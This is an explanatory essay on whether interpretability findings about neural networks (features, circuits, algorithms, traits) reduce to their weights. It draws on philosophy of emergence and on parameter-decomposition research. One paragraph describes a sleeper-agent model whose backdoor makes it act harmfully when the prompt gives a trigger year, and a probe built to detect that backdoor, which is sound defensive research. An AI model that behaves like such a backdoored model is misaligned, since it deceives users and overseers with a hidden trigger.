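# Do interpretability findings about neural networks reduce to their weights?

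## Weights, activations and what interpretability methods report

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, has billions of weights.

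Interpretability researchers report that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, a circuit that finds state capitals, an algorithm for addition, or a trait such as a tendency to refuse requests. The file of weights contains none of these labels. The descriptions may be shorthand for facts about weights that would take too long to write out, or they may state regularities that a list of weights cannot express or explain. People on both sides accept that the weights and the input together determine the output or, in the many language models that choose each next word at random, the probability of each word. They disagree about explanation, causation and prediction.

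### A forward pass in small numbers

One run of a network from input to output is a forward pass. Suppose a single layer receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and contains two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$n_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad n_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

The layer then adds the neurons' contributions to the numbers it received, and its output is $(x_1+2n_1,\;x_2-n_2)$. Here is the same layer on two inputs:

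| | Input (1, 2) | Input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| $n_2$ | 2 | 3 |
| Output | (1, 0) | (7, −2) |

The weights are the multipliers and constants in the formulas, such as the 2 in front of $n_1$. Training sets them, and they are the same in both columns. The numbers in the table are activations, which change with the input. The input also determines which weights affect the output. On (1, 2), the multiplier 2 has no effect because $n_1$ is zero.

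Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that stacks many such layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. In every layer, attention modules move information between token positions, and a block of neurons much like the toy layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position. Each module adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

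$$h_\ell = h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k+\text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token and the other terms are the modules' outputs. The formula omits a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can ask what any one module put into it. An analyst can also treat the vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, and look for meaningful directions in that space.

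### Intervening on a run

Researchers with access to a network can change its activations partway through a run, without changing its weights, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to its average. Ablating $n_2$ on input (1, 2) changes the output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. If $n_1$ is given the value 2 that it takes on input (3, 1), the output for (1, 2) becomes (5, 0). Steering adds a chosen vector, scaled to some strength. Adding three times (0, 1) to the layer's output gives (1, 3).

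An experiment can show that changing a component changes the network's behaviour without showing what operation the component performs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish these as causal relevance and causal role. They cite work in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by amounts that varied across inputs. In such cases, the measured effect reflects both what the head did and how the rest of the network responded to its removal.

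### Five kinds of result

A probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains to read some property off a network's activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor that makes it behave normally when the prompt gives one year, such as 2023, and harmfully when it gives another. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, the team averaged the activations over prompts in which an assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average over matching prompts with the answer no to get a direction. Scoring new inputs along that direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The team attributed this to the distance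 between the two groups of activations, which is so large that many directions would separate them. The information is therefore present in the activations, but the probe's accuracy doesn't establish whether the network uses it along this direction.

Single neurons often make poor units of description, because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition: a network may encode more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Analysts train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

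$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input. Training penalises reconstruction error and also the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek among other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge. That is good evidence for the label, since the team had chosen the label from texts where the feature was active and then intervened where it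 was not. The decomposition as a whole is rougher. Reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which can leave up to 35% unaccounted for. In the largest autoencoder about 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Features describe what a network represents, whereas a circuit is a subset of its components and connections said to work together to produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for a question that requires getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing identified 257 neurons with high estimated contributions. The researchers then selected by hand 23 of these that had especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, matching those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different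 model with different units. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Steering the group labelled "state" left the top answer unchanged, so the evidence for that part of the circuit is weaker.

Other tests also support the intermediate step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a test on 100 questions of this form, half about US states and half about countries. An automatic procedure recovered the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing the intermediate step lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability. *MicroLens* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration in the model Gemma-3-4B. Replacing the direction for Texas with the one for California at the word "Dallas" changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

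Some findings describe a procedure without specifying the components that carry it out. Researchers have trained many small networks on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2, and have published circuit descriptions of them that seemed to conflict. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these networks have different weights but share one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

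A trait is a tendency in the whole model's behaviour across many prompts, such as honesty, flattery or readiness to refuse. Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 2024 using a method similar to that of the sleeper-agent probe. They subtracted the average activation on prompts the model accepts from the average on prompts it refuses, and searched across layers and token positions for the difference that was most effective. Intervening along this direction strongly changes refusal behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction need not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

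### Marr's levels

Many authors sort interpretability results with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the scheme with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds nine. It might be implemented in gears or silicon.

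| Result | Subject matter | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper-agent probe | Information present in activations | Implementation |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | A direction and its meaning | Implementation or algorithmic |
| Dallas–Texas–Austin circuit | Which neurons carry which step | Implementation, tied to an algorithm |
| Modular-addition procedure | The steps, whatever carries them | Algorithmic |
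| Refusal | What the model does across prompts | Computational |

Some researchers would fill in the last column differently. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, assign sparse autoencoders to the implementation level, together with circuits and patching, while He and colleagues place them at the algorithmic level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes mechanistic work as strongest at the implementation level and as meeting the study of behaviour at the algorithmic level. The modular-addition paper even describes its shared algorithm as a computational-level solution. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and the feature row shows why. The claim "This direction stands for the Golden Gate Bridge" takes a vector that anyone can compute from the network and gives it a meaning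 that appears nowhere in the arithmetic. The dispute about reduction is largely about this link between vector and meaning.

### Full access without understanding

Interpretability researchers have more complete access to an open model than neuroscientists have to a brain. They can read every weight, record every activation, and repeat any intervention exactly. In one sense, they can also always explain an output by giving the complete trace of the computation on that input, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the "straightforward explanation". The trace is a formal proof that the network produces that output. The arithmetic for (1, 2) above is one example. For a model with eight billion weights, a trace contains billions of multiplications per token, and the paper describes such traces as typically neither concise nor illuminating.

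In biology, a full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour, as He and colleagues note. Locating the right part of a system is not enough either. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study that located layers carrying factual information in a language model. Intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the study's researchers may have misjudged what the layers do, because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model arrives at its answer.

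Even small networks can be hard to explain fully. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts, from 2023 to 2025, of networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems that includes modular addition. Each later team found the earlier accounts incomplete, although the weights were available throughout. Barez and colleagues also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

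A trace is also limited to one input, but people want to know what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers call inputs in-distribution when they resemble those used to train a network or to establish a finding about it, and out-of-distribution when they do not. An analyst who had seen only inputs with $x_1\le x_2$ could truthfully report that the toy layer passes the first number through unchanged. That report is wrong for (3, 1), where the same weights turn 3 into 7. Anyone can predict this exception in a layer with so few weights, but nobody can predict such exceptions in a language model. Barez and colleagues list features, circuits and steering vectors among the tools that can degrade when the inputs shift.

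Researchers may know a network's weights and also have a high-level description of the network, established on some set of inputs and interventions. The weights and any given input determine every activation and the output. The question is whether a full account of the weights, and of the arithmetic the network performs with them on each input, already contains everything the description asserts, explains and predicts. If it does, the description is only a shorter version of that account. Otherwise, the description captures something the account leaves out, and a further question is which inputs and interventions it holds for.

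## What it would mean for a finding to reduce to the weights

People who say that a feature or a circuit "reduces to" the weights may be making any of four claims, and a network with two neurons is enough to tell them apart. Write ReLU for the operation that replaces a negative number with zero. The network takes two inputs and adds the outputs of its neurons:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

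At most one of the two terms is above zero, and that term equals the gap between the inputs, so the network computes $|x_1-x_2|$. When each input is 0 or 1, the output is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, which is the function "exclusive or", or XOR. "This network computes XOR" is a high-level description. The lower-level facts are four input weights (1, −1, −1 and 1), two output weights of 1, and the wiring between them.

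### Four claims

Supervenience means that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level. Computing XOR supervenes on the wiring and weights, because two networks that match in both cannot differ in whether they compute it. The reverse does not hold, because swapping the two neurons reorders the weights without changing the function.

Derivability in principle is a stronger claim. It requires that someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could work out the description. The short argument above is such a derivation.

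An aggregate property depends only on the amounts of a system's parts, not on their arrangement. If computing XOR were an aggregate property of a network's weights, counting how many weights have each value would be enough to determine whether the network computes it.

The last claim is that facts about the weights fully explain why the network has the property.

Hardly anyone disputes that what a network computes supervenes on its weights together with its wiring, its input and any random choice of words. For a trait such as refusing most harmful requests, the set of requests must be included too. Meaning is a harder case. *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006), a paper in the philosophy of biology, gives the example of fitness, which depends on an organism's environment as well as on the organism. Philosophers call this wide supervenience. The meaning of a label such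 as "Golden Gate Bridge" may likewise depend on the text the network learned from, or on a bridge in California, neither of which is in the weights.

It is easy to accept that a finding about a single input can be derived from the weights, since a computer can check it by running the network. Claims about all inputs are much harder to check, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token prompts. A derivation also needs definitions of its high-level terms. For example, arithmetic can show that a network computes $|x_1-x_2|$, but concluding that it computes XOR also requires the definition of XOR. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of honesty, so people who agree about every number in a model can still disagree about whether its honesty can be derived from those numbers.

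Few researchers would call a network's behaviour an aggregate property of its weights, but some critics argue against reduction as though it required aggregation. Most of the real disagreement is about explanation, and much of it is about whether an account of organised parts counts as a lower-level explanation.

### Wimsatt's test for an aggregate

Wimsatt gives four conditions for an aggregate property. The property stays the same when parts are rearranged or exchanged for equivalent ones. Adding or removing parts changes at most its amount. Taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces makes no difference to it. The parts do not cooperate or inhibit one another in producing it. Few properties meet all four conditions, and mass is the only example in Wimsatt's table that does. Even volume fails, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately.

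The overall size of a network's weights passes, if the parts are individual weights. Researchers usually measure it with a norm, whose square is

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_i w_i^2$$

The squared weights of the XOR network sum to 6. Each weight adds its own square regardless of the others, so the order and grouping of the weights don't matter, and an extra weight changes the total but not what the other weights add to it.

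Computing XOR fails. Let the two neurons exchange their weights on $x_2$, and the network becomes

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)=|x_1+x_2|$$

| Input | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rearranged network, $g$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both networks contain the same weights in different positions, so their weights have the same sum, average, variance, norm and histogram. Each input also still has one weight of 1 and one of −1. We can't identify which network computes XOR from any statistic that ignores position, but we can from a list of every weight with its position. The example therefore counts against aggregation, but not against supervenience or derivability.

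XOR fails other conditions too. Removing the second neuron leaves $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which on binary inputs means "$x_1$ but not $x_2$", a different function rather than a smaller amount of XOR. On the input (1, 1), the weights of 1 and −1 cancel inside each neuron, which is inhibition.

Whether the rearrangement condition holds depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are whole neurons, the output on any input is the sum of two contributions, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. Wimsatt reports the same pattern in genetics. In the classical model, the frequencies of different types of egg and sperm cell satisfy the condition when the parts are chromosomes but violate it when the parts are genes.

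### Contributions to a language model's output

Language models have an important property that passes in part. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score called a logit. If one ignores the rescaling step, the logit for token $t$ is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector $u_t$ for that token. Because the stream is a sum, so is the logit:

$$\text{logit}_t=u_t\cdot h_0+\sum_k\left(u_t\cdot\text{Attn}_k+u_t\cdot\text{MLP}_k\right)$$

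Each module therefore makes a direct contribution, and on a single run the contributions can be added in any order or grouping. An analyst cannot use them alone to predict what would happen without a module, because later modules take the output of earlier ones as input. For example, applying the toy layer that turns (3, 1) into (7, −2) a second time gives (25, −6). If the first number is a logit, its value of 25 consists of 3 from the input, 4 from the first layer and 18 from the second. Ablating the first layer removes its contribution of 4 and also reduces the second layer's contribution from 18 to 4, because the second layer then receives (3, 1). The logit therefore falls by 18, whereas it would fall by only 4 if the contributions were independent. In a real transformer, the rescaling step adds another interaction, because it divides every contribution by a number that depends on all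 of them.

Wimsatt warns that researchers tend to find special conditions under which a system behaves almost like an aggregate, and later forget the conditions. One of his examples is a chain of amplifiers. If each is perfectly linear, the total amplification is the product of the individual amplifications, in any order. Real amplifiers are linear only over a range of signals, and outside that range the order matters. Similarly, a finding that one module supplies 40% of a logit holds for the run on which someone measured it, and may not hold for others.

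The biologist Richard Levins, whose work Wimsatt builds on, distinguished between aggregates, "composed" systems such as an engineer's circuit, and "evolved" systems. An engineer can specify each part of a circuit in isolation. The parts of an evolved system developed together, and it may be hard to say what the relevant parts are. A trained network has features of both. Each neuron's formula is available in isolation, but training adjusted all the neurons together, and the parts useful for explanation may be directions or groups that a wiring diagram would not show.

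### Weak and strong emergence

Some people use "emergence" to mean a failure of aggregation. Wimsatt (1997) defines it this way in *Aggregativity* and holds that it is compatible with reduction. In a later paper, Wimsatt uses an electronic oscillator to show why. None of its parts, a coil, a capacitor and a resistor, oscillates by itself. They oscillate when connected in the right way to a voltage source, and we can derive the frequency from the properties of the parts using a standard theory.

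Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, give the simpler example of two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither can do so alone. They call this organizational emergence, and distinguish it from epistemic emergence, where people cannot predict the whole from the parts, and from ontic emergence, where no account of the organized parts would be enough to explain the whole. XOR in two neurons is emergent only in the organizational sense. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, objects that definitions in terms of parts and wholes make many ordinary properties emergent, and the toothpick example supports this objection.

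The philosopher Mark Bedau defines a narrower notion in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Under these rules, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly. People had to run it to find out whether it would grow forever, and it settled down after 1,103 steps.

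In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau contrasts this with a rule under which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. A single live cell then becomes a square $2n+1$ cells wide after $n$ steps. The formula gives the square's width after a million steps without anyone having to run them, so the square is not weakly emergent.

According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some philosophers object that a definition based on derivation can only concern human knowledge. Bedau answers that the definition depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, whether or not anyone has found it. If none exists, even an enormously fast calculator would have to go through the steps.

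A strongly emergent property supervenes on the parts, yet has causal powers that the parts and their interactions do not account for, including powers to affect the parts themselves. Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". In 1997 he observed that its recent defenders kept citing the same old papers on embryonic cells and consciousness.

Neural networks provide no evidence for strong emergence. An analyst can recompute every activation from the ones before it and get the same values the network produced, apart from rounding. If a refusal feature had causal power beyond that of the activations that make it up, some of the network's values would differ from the recomputed ones. A power that never changed any value would not affect the output. Experimenters steer a network by adding numbers to its activations, and the network then computes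 later activations from the changed ones with its usual arithmetic. Steering therefore doesn't require a higher-level cause acting on lower-level parts, though it may look like one.

### Computational irreducibility

Bedau connects weak emergence with Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no essentially simpler computation gives its result, so even someone who knows all its rules has no shortcut to the outcome.

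The XOR network has a shortcut, because $|x_1-x_2|$ gives the output directly. Small networks that perform modular addition also have one wherever they answer correctly, because anyone can predict the output by doing the modular addition directly. It is unknown how much of a large language model's behaviour has shortcuts. Some of the arithmetic can certainly be skipped on any given input, such as multiplications by an activation of zero. A single forward pass also ends after a fixed number of layers. Long outputs are a better candidate for irreducibility, because the model adds each token to its input before computing the next, and a small early difference can change everything that follows.

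A system can follow reliable large-scale laws even if its exact behaviour is irreducible. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a live cell survives only if exactly three neighbours are alive. Every starting pattern quickly collapses into, at most, a few small remnants that stay still or blink. Bedau treats this as a law about the whole system. People learned it by watching many runs, and they still have to run a pattern to find out which remnants it leaves.

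Most interpretability findings about language models are likewise generalised from experiments rather than derived from the weights alone. Researchers inferred the Dallas circuit, for example, from experiments on particular prompts. Such findings can be correct and useful, but their reliability depends on which inputs researchers tested, whereas the proof that $f$ computes $|x_1-x_2|$ covers every pair of numbers.

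### Complete knowledge of the parts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts. They still call networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism", because researchers know every part exactly but do not understand the system. They compare this with a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. The variables that would let researchers understand the system are features, which are generally neither neurons nor weights. Researchers must therefore posit features and look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

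The gap they describe is real, but it is weak evidence that the lower level fails to explain the higher. It may only reflect how much a person can take in, which would make it what Povich and Craver call epistemic emergence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's wording fits that reading. They describe emergent phenomena as not apparent from the low-level facts alone, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could derive them from those facts.

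Their remedy is also reductive by Wimsatt's standard. They want explanations whose intermediate stages match the network's activations layer by layer, and Wimsatt counts any account of a property in terms of interacting parts as a reductive explanation. They object to the belief that exact knowledge of each part is enough. Getting the explanations they want depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If the conjecture is false, the organised weights could still explain a network's behaviour in Wimsatt's sense, but no human would understand the explanation.

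### The case for studying networks from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that trying to explain models by their neurons and circuits rests on a mistaken assumption. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. In their view, large models are complex systems of the same kind, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, so researchers should start from large-scale patterns.

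They also argue that a useful explanation, which has to fit in a person's head, is too small to capture what an advanced model's terabytes of weights do. If a paragraph could capture it, a far simpler model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation will also leave out rare cases, where many safety risks arise. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the related view that faithful explanations become too complex to be useful as systems grow.

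Hendrycks and Hiscott base the rest of their case on the field's record up to early 2025. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a specific task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest.

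The analogy with weather supports a choice of method that may often be right, but it does not show that high-level descriptions are irreducible. As evidence for their approach, Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than each one in isolation. A mechanist can agree, since Povich and Craver define a mechanism by the organisation of its parts, which distinguishes it from an aggregate. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook similarly argue that divide-and-conquer methods fail to show how a system works as a whole, but they recommend more mechanistic interpretability, aimed at functional organisation.

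The argument from size is strong against the possibility of a short and complete account of a whole model. It is weaker against an account of one behaviour, which can be short because it leaves out nearly everything else. The worry about rare cases is sound, but it applies at least as much to representation engineering, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit. It gives researchers using either approach a reason to state which inputs their descriptions cover.

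The record has also improved since they wrote. For example, automatic methods have traced the intermediate step in questions like the one about Dallas. But those questions are simple, so the result does not answer the doubts about harder tasks.

### What emergence should mean for language models

Meteorologists can ignore molecules because pressure, temperature and a few other bulk quantities are enough for a forecast. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, build their account of emergence on this point. On their account, anyone who claims emergence in a language model should identify coarse-grained variables inside it, meaning a small number of quantities that each summarise many details. These variables should "screen off" the weights and activations, so that once somebody knows the variables, the weights and activations add nothing to the prediction.

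Machine-learning researchers have often used "emergence" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In a well-known example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. Later work found that some of these jumps become gradual under a more continuous measure of success. For Krakauer and colleagues, a sudden jump would not be enough to establish emergence. A program that works only once its last piece is in place also improves suddenly, but it need not have reorganised.

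Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious about systems that absorb structure from outside. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms interact collectively, and nobody designed or trained it to do so. But training adjusts each weight in a language model individually to fit an enormous body of text, so an impressive ability might be a copy of structure in the text, with no compact internal model behind it. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot show whether a compact internal model exists, and that researchers have to look inside.

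One candidate that Krakauer and colleagues consider is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal representation of the board. If the board position makes all other details irrelevant to the network's predictions, two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position, with the same player to move, should produce the same predictions. Krakauer and colleagues leave the case open. They consider the evidence that the network uses the representation to be weak, and another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics".

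This sense of emergence is in tension with Bedau's. Krakauer and colleagues look for a compact description that predicts the system, while Bedau requires that there be no shorter way to derive the system's behavior than to simulate it. The variant of the Game of Life that always collapses follows a simple general law, but only a simulation can supply the details. Two researchers who use different senses can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether one of its abilities is emergent.

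Screening off is also a stricter test than most circuit experiments use. Replacing a model's representation of Texas with its representation of California shows that the variable "state" affects which capital the model outputs. For that variable to screen off the details, the answer would also have to stay the same whenever the state does, regardless of whether the prompt mentions Dallas or Houston or what else varies in the activations.

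## Attempts to build descriptions directly from the weights

The most direct way to show that high-level descriptions reduce to weights would be to build one from the weights. Researchers in parameter decomposition try to split a network's weights into pieces that each carry out one recognisable part of the computation. Those working on compact proofs turn an explanation of a network into a theorem about its accuracy, which they prove from the weights. Both approaches are more ambitious than sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations without identifying the weights that produced them.

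### Splitting a weight matrix

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simpler ones, $W=P_1+\dots+P_n$, so that only a few of them matter on any one input. For example,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P_1}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{P_2}$$

On the input (1, 0), the output is (4, 1). It comes entirely from $P_1$, so deleting or halving $P_2$ does not change it. On (0, 1), the output is (2, 3), which comes entirely from $P_2$. If inputs nearly always contain a single nonzero number, it is reasonable to say the layer has two mechanisms, one for each input feature.

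*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method for finding such components. A component can extend across a whole network. In the paper's example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve many neurons in several layers and still be one component, which an analyst could delete on any input that doesn't require that fact. APD trains a set of components on three objectives at once.

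The faithfulness objective penalises the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.

To compute the minimality objective, APD first estimates how much each component matters for a given input, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. It then runs the network with the sum of the $k$ most important components in place of its weights, and penalises any departure from the original output.

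The simplicity objective favours components of low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. $P_1$ has rank one because all its outputs are multiples of (4, 1). Rank is hard to optimise directly, so APD penalises a smooth substitute computed from each matrix's singular values.

APD works only for a narrow range of settings, and the researcher has to guess $k$ in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the guess. Their method, SPD, builds each matrix from rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A small auxiliary network predicts each piece's causal importance $g_c(x)$ on input $x$, from 0 (an analyst can delete it) to 1 (the output depends on it). Training then multiplies each piece by a random number

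$$m_c=g_c(x)+\bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)\,r_c,\qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

A piece with importance 1 stays whole, one with importance 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its size, and one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. SPD keeps APD's faithfulness objective and penalises changes in the output under these random reductions. A further penalty, $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$, keeps the importances low. Without it, SPD could satisfy the other objectives by treating every piece as important.

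Reducing components by random amounts helps reveal ones that cancel each other out. Suppose someone adds two more components to the example, $R$ and $-R$, where $R$ turns (1, 0) into (5, 0). The four components still sum to $W$. For the input (1, 0), deleting both additions leaves the output at (4, 1), so a test that removes all the components judged unimportant together would not detect them. Deleting only $-R$ gives (9, 1). Random reductions rarely shrink both by the same amount, so they change the output and expose the pair.

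### Results in toy models

Both teams began with small networks where they could argue for what the right components should be. One network compresses five input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each of the five columns in its weight matrix matters only when its own feature is present, so the teams expected five components. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition can find at most two. APD and SPD both found five, pointing in almost exactly the right directions. APD's components were about 11% too small, and SPD's were within 1% of the right size.

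Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so its functions can't be matched one to one with neurons. Both methods split the input matrix into 100 components, one for each function, with each component spread over many neurons. Here the weight-based approach succeeded in recovering units that the network's wiring diagram does not show.

APD split the output matrix of one network into about 100 components, while SPD, applied to the same network, found what amounts to a single component of rank 50. Braun and colleagues had argued for the first answer. Bushnaq and colleagues now think it came from a poor choice of $k$, and their evidence is fairly good, since SPD's components match the network's computations more closely. But SPD also splits the matrix into roughly one piece per feature if the penalty on importance is too strong. In that case the importances fall well below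 1 and the reconstruction gets worse, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong. Checking that the components add up to the weights could not have settled the question, because both sets do so approximately.

### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 1/120 the size of the Llama model in which researchers traced the Dallas circuit. In addition to reducing supposedly unimportant pieces at random, they used an optimiser to find the reductions that damage the output most, and penalised that damage during training. They also penalised pieces that are important on many inputs, to break up any that combine unrelated functions.

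The method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, only 205 were important at any one token position. Many had interpretable roles. For example, two subcomponents in an attention layer jointly detect the word "it" with a linking verb such as "is". Editing one subcomponent by hand changed which emoticons the model predicts, which supports the proposed account of what it does.

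The short description is less accurate, however. The original model had a loss, or prediction error, of 2.71, and the full set of subcomponents had 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. Reducing the supposedly unimportant subcomponents in certain combinations can also make the predictions much worse. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when two sets of predictions match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging reductions and 40.2 after 320 steps.

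It is unclear how much this fragility matters. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone searching hard enough can exploit faint noise in pieces that rarely matter, so demanding perfect robustness would rule out some descriptions that seem correct. They have not settled how much robustness to require, but they suggest asking which deletions an analyst would realistically make, and on which inputs.

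### Explanations as short proofs

Anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour with less effort than running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks answered correctly on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

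Their explanation is that the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The team used parts of this explanation to build 102 proof strategies. One uses the fact that if one of these networks answers correctly on certain simplified versions of a sequence, each with at most three distinct numbers, it also answers correctly on the sequence itself. This leaves far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs group small numbers together and assume the worst case within each group, or replace the attention calculation with an approximation and a limit on its error.

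| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check simplified sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also group small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
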